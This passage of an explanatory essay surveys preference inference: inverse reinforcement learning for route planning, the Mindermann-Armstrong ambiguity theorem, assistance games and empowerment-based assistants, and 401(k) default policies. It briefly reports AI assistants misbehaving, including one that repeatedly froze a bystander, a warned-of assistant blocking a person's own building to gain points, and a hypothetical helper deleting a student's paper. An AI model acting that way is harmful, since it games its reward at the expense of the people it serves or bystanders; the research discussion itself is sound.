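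More than half of the gain in the test cities appears only when each road segment has its own adjustment. Those adjustments help predict new trips on familiar roads, but they can't help predict the use of a new road, and making such predictions was one of the reasons for fitting a reward function. The rewards also reflect local habits, and a model trained in one region did worse when used to forecast routes in another. The reported gains come from an out-of-sample test on familiar roads, so they don't show how well the model transfers to new roads or regions.

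The study doesn't settle whether reward functions forecast routes better than behavioural predictors do. Barnes and colleagues compared their model with the fastest route, with the hand-tuned penalties and with other forms of inverse reinforcement learning. They didn't test a model that copies drivers directly, because they had ruled such models out as impractical for their purpose.

In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (2023), a Google blog post, Barnes reports that the model also brought "intuitive wins" in live experiments comparing it with the existing planner, but he gives no figures. In one example, Google Maps had been sending drivers in Nottingham on a long detour to avoid a road that the map listed as private because it has a large gate. The gate is almost never closed, and people were driving through it without trouble, so the fitted model gave that stretch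 a large positive reward and began to suggest it.

This helped drivers in Nottingham because the reward corrected a mistake in the map, not because drivers there like passing gates. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of their learned rewards don't reflect what users prefer.

### Matching drivers and serving them

An exact match shows that the planner predicted the driver's route, not that the route was good for the driver. A driver might take a slow road every day because she has never heard of a faster one. The planner would get full marks for suggesting the slow road and none for telling her about the faster one, although she would probably be grateful to hear of it. The drivers in Google's data were also using a navigation app, so some may have taken a route mainly because the app suggested it.

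Matching drivers' routes is still a reasonable stand-in for benefit in many cases. Drivers know things that the map leaves out, such as that a gate stays open or that a junction is frightening in the rain, and a planner that learns from them can pass that knowledge on to people who don't know the area. Matching fails as a stand-in where drivers are regularly mistaken, because the planner passes on their mistakes too.

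Ziebart and colleagues point out that if drivers judge routes by a weighted sum of minutes and turns, a model whose trips have the same average minutes and turns as theirs does exactly as well by the drivers' own standard, even if its weights are wrong. This holds only for a model that imitates the drivers, taking the shortcut on 20% of trips because they do. The weights matter for a route planner because it suggests the route with the highest reward every time.

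### Three drivers who take the same roads

Imagine a driver who takes the main road every day. In any other situation, too, she takes the route with the lowest cost, counting 0.2 for each minute and 0.4 for each turn. We could explain her behaviour in at least three ways:

| What she wants | Main road | Shortcut | Ring road | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, simple trips | −4.8 | −5.8 | −5.6 | Highest reward |
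| Long, complicated trips | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5.6 | Lowest reward |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | A fixed rule: least 0.2 × minutes + 0.4 × turns |

The second driver is anti-rational. She loves long trips full of turns and reliably picks the route she will enjoy least. The third follows her rule as a reflex and doesn't care how she gets to work. All three take the main road. If a bypass opens that takes 16 minutes with one turn, all three will switch to it, because its cost is only 3.6.

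They need different help, though. We should tell the first driver about the bypass and find the second the longest route through the town's back streets. The third doesn't need a route planner, because every route is equally good for her.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem applies to all behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the person's wants into actions, including any mistakes. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the rewards and always produces the behaviour. So our driver's choices could even come from a desire to pass petrol stations, combined with a planner that is very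 bad at satisfying it.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities that are less serious. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which routes are best, so it does no harm if we can't tell the two versions apart. And if one trip leaves open whether a driver minds turns or traffic lights, we can watch her on other trips. More observation doesn't help with the three drivers in the table, because Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem holds even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

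A preference for simpler explanations gives us almost no reason to choose the first driver over the others. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The first driver's program contains her costs and an instruction to choose the highest reward. We get the second driver by putting a minus sign in front of the rewards and another in the instruction. We get the third by keeping the program as her fixed rule and adding a line that sets all the rewards to zero. Each change takes only a few characters, so the three programs are almost the same length.

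The same is true for any person. Every planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour can be used to generate the behaviour, so together they can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The driver who wants nothing is hardly more complex than her behaviour, which puts her among the simplest explanations there are. (So is a driver whose only wish is to make each turn at the moment she makes it, which is the wrapper from the earlier section on explanation.)

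Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the true account of a real person is usually more complex than these empty ones. It has to include what she does, which of her actions are mistakes, and how large each mistake is. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and how strong it is for wine. If they are right, a preference for simplicity actively favours the wrong answer. They present this argument as a conjecture because they have no formal definition of a reasonable account of someone's wants. Their results on simplicity also assume a sensible programming language.

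We may still be able to know what other people want. Most of us would dismiss the anti-rational driver at once. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions don't come from observing behaviour or from preferring simple explanations. An algorithm also needs to get these assumptions from another source.

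### Assuming that people are roughly rational

The maximum-entropy model assumes that drivers are more likely to take routes they prefer. This assumption rules out the driver who loves long trips and the one who wants nothing. The model treats occasional lapses, such as missing an exit, as noise.

The assumption is less helpful when people keep making the same mistake. Suppose a fourth driver cares only about time but believes that every turn adds two minutes to the map's estimate. She thinks that the main road takes 24 minutes, the shortcut 29 and the ring road 28. If each of those minutes adds 0.2 to a route's total, the totals are 4.8, 5.8 and 5.6, the same as for the driver who dislikes turns. The two drivers make the same choices on every map, but the main road is best for the driver who dislikes turns, while the fourth driver would save three minutes by taking the shortcut.

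Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give an example from outside driving. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. An algorithm that accounts for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a job will take, can infer that she wanted to finish on time. One that assumes she is impatient instead might infer that she enjoys writing through the night. It could then try to help by deleting the paper so that she can write it again.

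### Learning the mistakes along with the goals

Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's mistakes from data instead of guessing them in advance. One of their methods uses tasks in which the person's goal is known. Suppose both of our drivers have to get a relative to hospital as fast as possible. The driver who dislikes turns will take the shortcut, because only time matters on this trip, while the one who misjudges turns will stay on the main road. We can then correct for her mistake when we interpret her ordinary trips.

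The method assumes that we know what someone wants on the special occasion and that she plans the same way on other days. Both assumptions are plausible here, but Shah and colleagues point out that people may well have different biases in different kinds of task. Their second method doesn't require known goals. It starts by assuming that the person plans close to optimally, then adjusts that estimate to fit the data. Without some such assumption, the data couldn't rule out the anti-rational driver.

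In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested this approach on simulated agents that moved around a grid in search of rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how each kind of agent planned, then used it to infer what the agents wanted. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the loss from that was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. Better networks could change that, but the researchers thought at the time that the best course for the foreseeable future was to combine data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

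A known bias can even make someone's goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so we can't tell which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so we can infer her preference from her route.

We could also ask the driver why she avoids the shortcut. If she says that it takes half an hour, we know that she is mistaken, and if she says that she hates turning across traffic, we don't need to correct her. A record of her routes doesn't contain this evidence. The theorem still applies in principle, because talking is behaviour too, and an anti-rational person might always say the opposite of what she wants. Taking people at their word is therefore another assumption, although a very reasonable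 one about driving. Mindermann and Armstrong have a more practical worry, which is that people's judgements about their own values and rationality can change with the order of the questions. Some people who were asked about the Allais choices also changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument.

### How much a wrong assumption costs

No model of human error will ever be perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a slightly wrong model can lead to either slightly wrong or wildly wrong inferred rewards. They proved that if actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a person can behave almost exactly as the model assumes and the algorithm can still infer a reward that is about as wrong as possible. The proof requires the person to deviate from the model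 at precisely the actions the algorithm happens to observe, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

They also proved a more encouraging result, which assumes that the probability of each action responds smoothly to the person's wants, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never turns her towards vanilla. Under this assumption, the average error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model lowers the limit on the error in the inferred reward.

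To test this on real people, Hong and colleagues had ten volunteers play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. Players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so assuming nearly perfect piloting gives misleading estimates. The estimates improved as the researchers made the assumed pilot more like the real ones, and small errors in the model never led to terrible estimates. The result is encouraging, but the algorithm had to find only a single number, and the players' goal of landing on the pad was already built into it.

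In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. They criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and for measuring error by the squared distance between reward functions. Suppose one function gives the main road 0.001 and the shortcut 0, and another reverses these values. The distance between the two functions is tiny, but they rank the routes in opposite order. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing the ranking.

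Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. They then work out how far people can depart from the standard models, including the maximum-entropy one, before the inferred reward may be off by more than a chosen amount. They conclude that very mild departures can cause very large errors. This result concerns what can be guaranteed, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the errors in Lunar Lander were moderate. But anyone who relies on inferred preferences needs evidence that the errors are moderate in their own case too.

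They add that this matters much less if the aim is only to imitate people, since a wrong reward function can still produce the right behaviour. If the driver who misjudges turns overestimates the delay by more than 45 seconds per turn, she will prefer the main road, even though the shortcut is three minutes faster. A planner that infers from her choice that she dislikes turns will predict her routes correctly, but it will also recommend the slower road. The planner could test that inference by showing her both travel times. If she then switches to the shortcut, she had probably misjudged the delay, and if she stays on the main road, she may really mind the turns.

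## Machine partners that help without knowing the person's goals

One participant in the 2011 argument asked how you could help someone without a utility function. A LessWrong post, *How to determine your utility function*, responded with advice on finding one's own. Researchers have since built machines that cook with people in a video game, merge in front of simulated drivers, build houses and complete code. Some of these machines model what the person wants, others model only what the person does, and a few don't represent the person's goals at all.

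### A kitchen for two

In the video game Overcooked, players run a kitchen together. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduces a simplified version for two cooks. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a plate. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. The five kitchen layouts are cramped or awkward, so the cooks have to coordinate.

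Programs for games like Go learn by playing against copies of themselves, so they choose moves as if their partner or opponent will play as they do. This does little harm in a competitive game, because an opponent's mistake only helps the program. Carroll and colleagues show how it can do harm in a cooperative game, using an example in which one branch leads to 8 points if the person then makes the best move and 1 point otherwise. A program that plays as if the person will make the best move takes that branch, and it gets the worst result in the game if the person slips up.

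The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a small neural network to imitate them. This network is a behavioural predictor that uses the positions of the cooks, onions and pots to give a probability for each possible action, without reference to points. They then trained a machine partner to earn as many points as possible when cooking with the imitation. They compared it with two partners trained without human play, one by practising with itself and the other with a varied group of programs.

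Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one type of partner. The partner trained with the imitation earned the most points in three kitchens and was about level with the better of its rivals in the other two. Its overall lead over each rival was statistically significant, and in some kitchens it and a person did better than two people playing together. The rivals were inflexible. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept going round in one direction and bumping into people until the people gave way.

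The partner trained by playing with itself was right about what people wanted, since everyone shared the same score, but wrong about how they would play. That made it a worse partner than one trained with a model that imitated human play without attributing goals to people. The better partner still had a goal, to earn points, which came from the rules of the game. In simulation, it usually earned more than a partner that only copied human play.

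The imitation's resemblance to people may matter less than it seems. The imitation behaves more erratically than a trained program, so its partner may have learned to cope with a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because practising with a varied group should have had the same benefit and didn't. *BCR-DRL* (2024) describes a category of later methods that instead train partners without a specific model of people.

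### Merging in front of a driver

The Overcooked experiment didn't include a model that infers people's goals from their behaviour. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), by Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), compared such a model with a black box. In the paper's simulation, a robot car in the middle of three lanes approaches two trucks that block the middle and right lanes, while another driver comes up behind. The robot car does best if it moves into the left lane ahead of her, because she will slow down to avoid a crash.

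The goal-based model assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of features, such as forward progress and distance from other cars, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights. The black box is a neural network that predicts her movements from the robot car's plan and the recent movements of both cars. Both models began with data on the driver alone on the road.

With no further data, the robot car with the goal-based model merged in front. That model included the driver's wish to avoid collisions, which implies that she will make room. The black box's data had no examples of her reacting to another car, so the robot car using it waited for her to pass. Data on her driving near a car that kept a constant speed improved the goal-based model's results but not the black box's. Data from the robot car's own trips didn't help the black box either, because the car never tried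 to merge in front, so the data never showed how she would respond. The black box caught up only when the researchers supplied examples of ideal merges, and it needed roughly ten times as much data.

Swamy and colleagues then violated the goal-based model's assumptions, for example by giving the simulated driver blind spots or having her plan only one step ahead. The goal-based model still performed better when data were scarce, but the black box caught up in most cases with enough data. When the researchers trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones, the goal-based model tended to transfer better, much as prospect theory transferred better than the random forest to new lotteries.

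Part of this success was luck. One altered driver was aggressive and wanted to stay ahead of the robot car. The goal-based model wrongly predicted that she would slow down, so the car merged in front of her. This turned out to be the better choice over the whole trip, but the car hadn't chosen it for that reason, since it planned only a few moments ahead. The researchers expect that black-box models would usually do better in the end if they had enough data of the right kind. All the drivers were simulated. The robot car also used its model of the driver's goals to get ahead of her, so modelling what someone wants doesn't by itself make a machine helpful to them.

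### Assistance games

An assistance game is a formal description of helping someone whose goal the helper doesn't know. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward

R(s, a, b; θ)

where s is the current situation, a the person's action, b the machine's action and θ whatever determines the person's goal. The person knows θ. The machine starts with only a probability for each possible θ, but its success depends on the true one. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, because the machine infers the reward while it is helping.

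Suppose a machine is helping someone build a wall and thinks they are equally likely to want two rows of blocks or three. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Starting the third row is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 points on average, while filling a gap in the bottom row earns 1 point either way, so the machine fills the gap. Then the person puts a block in the third row. If someone who wants three rows would do this 60% of the time, and someone who wants two would do it by mistake 10% of the time, the probability that they want three rows rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. Another block there is now worth about 0.7 points on average. The 60% and 10% are assumptions about how people act on their wants, so the difficulties of inferring what drivers want apply here too.

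*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies this game in an environment based on Minecraft, where a person builds a particular house out of blocks and the machine has to help without seeing the plan. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. A standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early on were wrong and lost it points.

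AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by simulating the results of different sequences of moves. Simulating an assistant's actions requires predicting the reward and what happens next, both of which depend on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to predict which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and uses these predictions in its simulations.

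To train it, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person. They compared several kinds with recordings of five real people:

| Model of the person | Error in predicting people's actions | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and searches for useful actions | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

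The error is the same kind of score as Centaur's, so lower is better. The model that only maximised reward predicted poorly, and the one that only imitated people built too slowly because its small mistakes accumulated. The researchers chose the combination, a hybrid much like the best models of lottery choices.

They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants based on imitation. One predicts what the person will do next and does it when it is confident, like software that completes a programmer's code. The other started from the same predictor and then learned to copy an expert human assistant. The simulated person finished about 90% of the house in every case:

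| Assistant | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the assistant that copied an expert 1.7, and the expert himself 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

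These results favour reasoning about goals over imitation, but the imitator that copied an expert had only nine recorded sessions to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation. The players' goals were also easier to infer than most people's, because the researchers gave them a blueprint to follow and AssistanceZero had trained on similar houses. It had no way to discover that someone would rather build the house alone. Laidlaw and colleagues also warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own correct blocks could gain by stopping the person from placing any.

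### Helping by keeping options open

Another approach doesn't infer any goal. It aims to increase the person's empowerment, meaning how much their actions affect what happens. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure this by the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state of the world. This is the average, over actions and outcomes, of

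log₂ [P(outcome, given the action) / P(outcome)]

A person in a hallway is equally likely to turn left, towards the garden, or right, towards the kitchen. If both doors work, the turn determines where they end up, and the mutual information between the turn and the destination is 1 bit. It falls to 0.31 bits if the garden door sticks half the time and they end up in the kitchen instead, and to 0 if the garden door never opens. An assistant that maximises empowerment will repair the door without knowing whether the person likes gardens. The full measure adds up such terms over time and counts later ones less.

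Myers and colleagues call their version effective empowerment because they calculate it from what the person tends to do, not from everything the person could do. This makes it much easier to estimate, but someone who always turns right has an effective empowerment of 0 in the hallway, whether or not the doors work. The measure therefore gives an assistant no reason to repair the kitchen door for someone determined to go to the kitchen.

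They tested the method in Overcooked with simulated people who imitated human play. These are the average rewards:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The empowerment assistant did best in all three kitchens, but the assistants it was compared with were weak. In two of the kitchens, the assistant that inferred a reward did hardly better than one acting at random, and in the third it did much worse. A better way of inferring rewards might have changed the ranking.

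Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward people get. They assume that people choose roughly by the logit formula, that every state is reachable, and that people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states of the world. The last assumption is about what people want, and it is not very plausible, because few people have any use for most of the possible states of, for example, their kitchen.

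### Finishing the obvious code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to programming. A coding assistant that writes too much may make a decision the programmer would have made differently, which the programmer then has to find and fix. The researchers therefore trained an assistant to write only what is predictable. They cut existing programs off at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that came next. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold.

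Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 98%, 95%, 90% and 40%. The first three have a combined probability of 84%, and adding the fourth lowers it to 34%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant writes the first three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

Eighteen people tried both this assistant, with a much lower threshold of about 6%, and an untrained version of the same model that could write up to 20 pieces at a time. Fourteen said they would enjoy using the trained version more. It made fewer suggestions than the untrained one (about 208 per person, compared with 333), but people accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%) and deleted less of what they had accepted. All the problems came from programming competitions, so results may differ for everyday code.

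This assistant predicts what the programmer will do and stops when its predictions become uncertain, without calculating how a suggestion will affect the programmer's later choices. Ellis and colleagues connect it to empowerment by a mathematical limit: an action that is easy to predict can carry little information about the future, so the programmer loses little control by leaving it to a machine. The method assumes that people want to avoid predictable typing, which is probably true of most programmers but not of someone practising for an exam. In the Minecraft experiment, an assistant based on the same principle hardly helped. The next block was often hard to predict even when the shape of the house was becoming clear, whereas an assistant that works out the shape can start on another part of the house.

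### More options for whom?

People sometimes want fewer options. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can no longer travel as freely, yet nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop them from having one. Empowerment ranks choices by how much they leave open, so it counts against any commitment that closes off more than it opens up.

Increasing one person's options can also reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small simulated rooms with walls and movable boxes. They compared an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment with one that inferred the user's goal and pursued it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random:

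| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Any decrease counts, so an assistant whose effects on the bystander were good or bad by chance would score around 50%, and only the 96% is alarming. When the assistant that pursued the user's goal could freeze the bystander for a few moments, it did so repeatedly. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The other assistant planned for a bystander who moved at random, so it had less reason to stop those movements. In some layouts, though, it stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach.

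So a more accurate idea of what the user wants can make things worse for everybody else. Maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the user's assistant had harmed the bystander. It had no significant effect in the rest, and the user reached fewer goals. Somebody has to decide how much each person's options should count, because the measure of empowerment doesn't determine that.

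### What a helper has to assume

A model of someone's behaviour is enough to help them when something else supplies the goal, as the scoring rules did in Overcooked. It can also be enough when the person would have done what the helper does anyway and is happy to be spared the effort. In other cases the helper needs some account of what the person wants, or at least of what is generally good for people. The empowerment assistants rely on an assumption about what is good for people. They maximise their own utility function, which scores situations by how much control the person has, and their designers assumed that people benefit from having more control.

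That account doesn't have to be a utility function fitted to the person. In *applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Kaj Sotala argued that there are endless ways to model someone's preferences and we should ask which is the most useful. The blueprint in Minecraft is one such model, since it shows what the finished house should look like without assigning a number to anything. Another participant in the 2011 argument preferred to wait until somebody had picked a specific short-term goal, then decide whether to help with it.

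A helper that might be wrong or can't do everything needs at least a rough utility function, which it might get by asking. If a wrong block bothers the builder as much as a correct one pleases them, the helper should place any block that is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong block is three times as bad, it should wait until it is 75% sure. If there is only time to finish either the roof or the windows, the blueprint doesn't show which matters more to the builder. Every player in the Minecraft study had one blueprint from start to finish. If a builder instead kept adding a third row in the morning and knocking it down in the afternoon, the helper would have to decide which of these choices to go by before it could work out a utility function.

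## Retirement saving: which of a person's choices to serve

US employers may have to decide which of an employee's choices to follow. Many run a 401(k), a workplace pension into which employees can pay a share of their wages. Employers often add a matching contribution, for example 50 cents for each dollar the employee pays in, up to a limit. If a new employee never fills in the enrolment form, the employer has to treat her silence as either refusing or agreeing to save.

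### What happens when the default changes

In the late 1990s a large US company stopped requiring new employees to sign up for its 401(k) and began enrolling them automatically. It paid 3% of their wages into the plan unless they chose another rate or opted out. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, found that 49% of employees hired in the year before the change participated, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after. About three-quarters of the participants in the later group contributed exactly 3%, a rate that few earlier employees had picked. Madrian and Shea put this down partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as advice.

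We can predict these choices fairly well without knowing what anyone wants. If we predict that new employees will end up with the default, meaning whatever happens if they ignore the form, we are right for about half of the earlier group and two-thirds of the later one.

The rule is much less useful for forecasting how much people save in the long run. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (which raises the contribution by 1% of pay each year unless the employee objects) or both. It compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from first-year contributions, and assuming that 85% of people would accept escalation, as earlier research suggested, would have given an average increase in saving of 2.6% of income.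 The paper's full estimate was 0.6%. Automatic enrolment alone also added 0.6%, escalation added 0.2% where enrolment was already automatic, and the two together added 0.8%.

Part of the difference arises because many employees who had to sign up for themselves did so later and caught up. Escalation was also less popular than expected. In a larger sample of 21 firms, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase and 29% the third. Many people also changed jobs before they had earned the right to keep the employer's contributions, and departing employees withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash. Suppose someone contributes 3% of her pay and her employer adds half as much, so she seems to be saving 4.5%. If she leaves too early to keep the employer's share and cashes out 40% of her own, she has saved only 1.8%.

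Nine firms are a small sample, and the estimate assumes that people who change jobs behave the same way at every later employer. When Choi and colleagues assumed the higher rate of accepting escalation that the pension manager Vanguard has reported, the estimated combined effect of the two policies rose to 1.1% of income, still far below the simple extrapolation.

### Two preferences from one person

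If automatic enrolment didn't deter anybody who would otherwise have joined, then of every 100 employees in Madrian and Shea's company, 49 would have joined under either rule, 14 would have stayed out under either, and 37 would have followed the default. Under one rule, someone in the last group prefers saving to not saving, and under the other she prefers the reverse, although she can choose from the same contribution rates under both.

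An economist can remove the contradiction by adding a cost of changing the default, such as the time it takes to read the form. The employee might then have one stable utility function and keep the default because changing it doesn't seem worth the trouble. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2011) used contributions at three companies that had changed their defaults to estimate how large this cost would have to be to explain employees' choices. About 40% of employees behaved as if changing cost them nothing. For the others, the average cost would have to exceed $3,200 for someone earning $40,000 a year. Bernheim and colleagues found it hard to believe that a typical employee would turn down even $100 to avoid choosing a contribution rate.

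The economist Taha Choukhmane, whose results Choi and colleagues summarise, explained similar behaviour with a cost of only $250, though that is still a lot for filling in a form. In his model, new employees lose little by waiting, because they gain the right to the employer's contributions gradually over two years and may leave before then. They can also contribute more later, as many people do. If he is right, much of the apparent contradiction disappears, and an adviser could serve the single utility function that remains.

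### Treating one of the choices as a mistake

Another way to keep a single utility function is to assume that the employee has a bias and try to remove it. The usual candidate is present bias, an extra preference for whatever is happening now. In the standard model, someone with present bias values a plan at

u(today) + β × [δ × u(tomorrow) + δ² × u(the day after) + …]

The factor δ is ordinary patience, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, shrinks everything that isn't immediate.

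Suppose that filling in the form costs an employee 50 units of utility on the day she does it and brings her 80 units later. Let β be 0.5 and ignore δ. Today the benefits are worth only 40 to her, so she leaves the form for another day. Filling it in next week is worth 0.5 × (80 − 50), or 15, to her now because both the cost and the benefits are in the future, so she intends to do it then. Next week she will put it off again. An analyst can estimate β by comparing the choices people make in advance with those they make on the day. The adviser then sets β to 1 and serves the resulting utility function, under which the employee should fill in the form.

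Gabriel Carroll, James Choi, David Laibson, Brigitte Madrian and Andrew Metrick used this standard in 2009 to work out the best default. They concluded that if present bias is strong, the employer should make everyone choose, for example by setting a default so extreme that hardly anyone would keep it. If present bias is weak, a more ordinary default is better.

The choices themselves show that the employee's plans and actions differ, but not which of them is wrong. Bernheim and colleagues point out that people may overthink distant choices and appreciate an experience properly only in the moment. The three drivers who took the same roads for different reasons posed the same problem. (A company that profits from impulsive choices, as some online platforms do, has its own reasons for counting those as the real ones.)

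Present bias also fits the pension data poorly. If changing the default costs employees the equivalent of about $30 and they foresee their own delays, β would have to be about 0.01, meaning they would value $100 of future benefits at $1. Most estimates of β are much higher. With a more usual value of 0.75, the model fits the data only if employees are almost completely convinced, day after day, that they are about to fill in the form. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could keep believing this for a year.

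### The inner rational agent

In economics, preference purification means reconstructing what someone would have chosen without errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that the method relies on an odd picture of human beings, in which each of us has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants to do.

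Even without forgetfulness, impatience and mistakes in arithmetic, the employee might have no settled preference for the adviser to find. She would know exactly how much a 3% contribution would give her each month at the age of 70, but she would still have to decide how much that matters compared with a better flat now. Good reasoning may not settle that question, and she might still lean towards whichever option the form presented as normal.

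Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how someone reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purifying her preferences means making them coherent, we don't have to suppose that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside her. This answers the psychological objection, but the adviser still has to choose among coherent sets of preferences, because the employee could become consistent either by always preferring to save 3% or by always preferring to save nothing.

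### Giving people options instead

Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, proposed in 2004 that economists should stop looking for true preferences and judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people. By this standard, a set of options is better than another if it includes all of the other's options and at least one more, whatever people would choose from it. A plan that allows contributions of up to 15% of pay is therefore better than one that allows only 10%, even for an employee who can't decide between 0% and 3%.

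The adviser can apply this standard without a utility function. It clearly counts against compulsory saving and in favour of offering people an extra account that they can lock until retirement. But it doesn't settle which default the employer should choose, because the employee has the same options under both. The employer still has to choose one, and Madrian and Shea's results suggest that the choice will affect more than a third of new staff.

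Sugden's opportunity standard also conflicts with purification over what should happen when people change jobs. Choi and colleagues suggest making old pension savings harder to withdraw, and they cite a model in which the best system locks up a large share of people's wealth until retirement. The model assumes that some people are much more present-biased than others. Under Sugden's standard, this restriction takes an opportunity away from everyone who might have wanted the money. People who would have spent it and regretted it may be glad of the restriction, but their gratitude doesn't count as a reason for it.

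### Ranking options only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep closer to what people choose. They count an option x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any of the circumstances the analyst counts as relevant, such as different defaults.

Suppose an employee makes these choices between contributing nothing, contributing 3%, and contributing 3% with a $20 voucher as a reward:

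| Options | Her choice if the default is nothing | Her choice if the default is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing or 3% | Nothing | 3% |
| Nothing or 3% with voucher | Nothing | 3% with voucher |
| 3% or 3% with voucher | 3% with voucher | 3% with voucher |
| All three | Nothing | 3% with voucher |

She never chooses 3% without the voucher when she could have 3% with it, so the criterion ranks 3% with the voucher higher. But she sometimes chooses saving nothing over each of the 3% options and sometimes does the opposite, so the criterion doesn't rank saving nothing against either. No utility function can represent this ranking. It would have to give saving nothing the same number as each of the 3% options, so those two would have equal numbers even though one ranks higher.

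The criterion also works when preferences run in a circle. Suppose the person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea picks tea when all three are on offer. The criterion then ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice, but it leaves tea and juice unranked, because she chooses juice from the pair and tea from the three. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the criterion's rankings never form a circle. If they did, we could offer her every option in the circle at once. She would have to choose one, but each is ranked below another, so she never chooses it when that other option is available.

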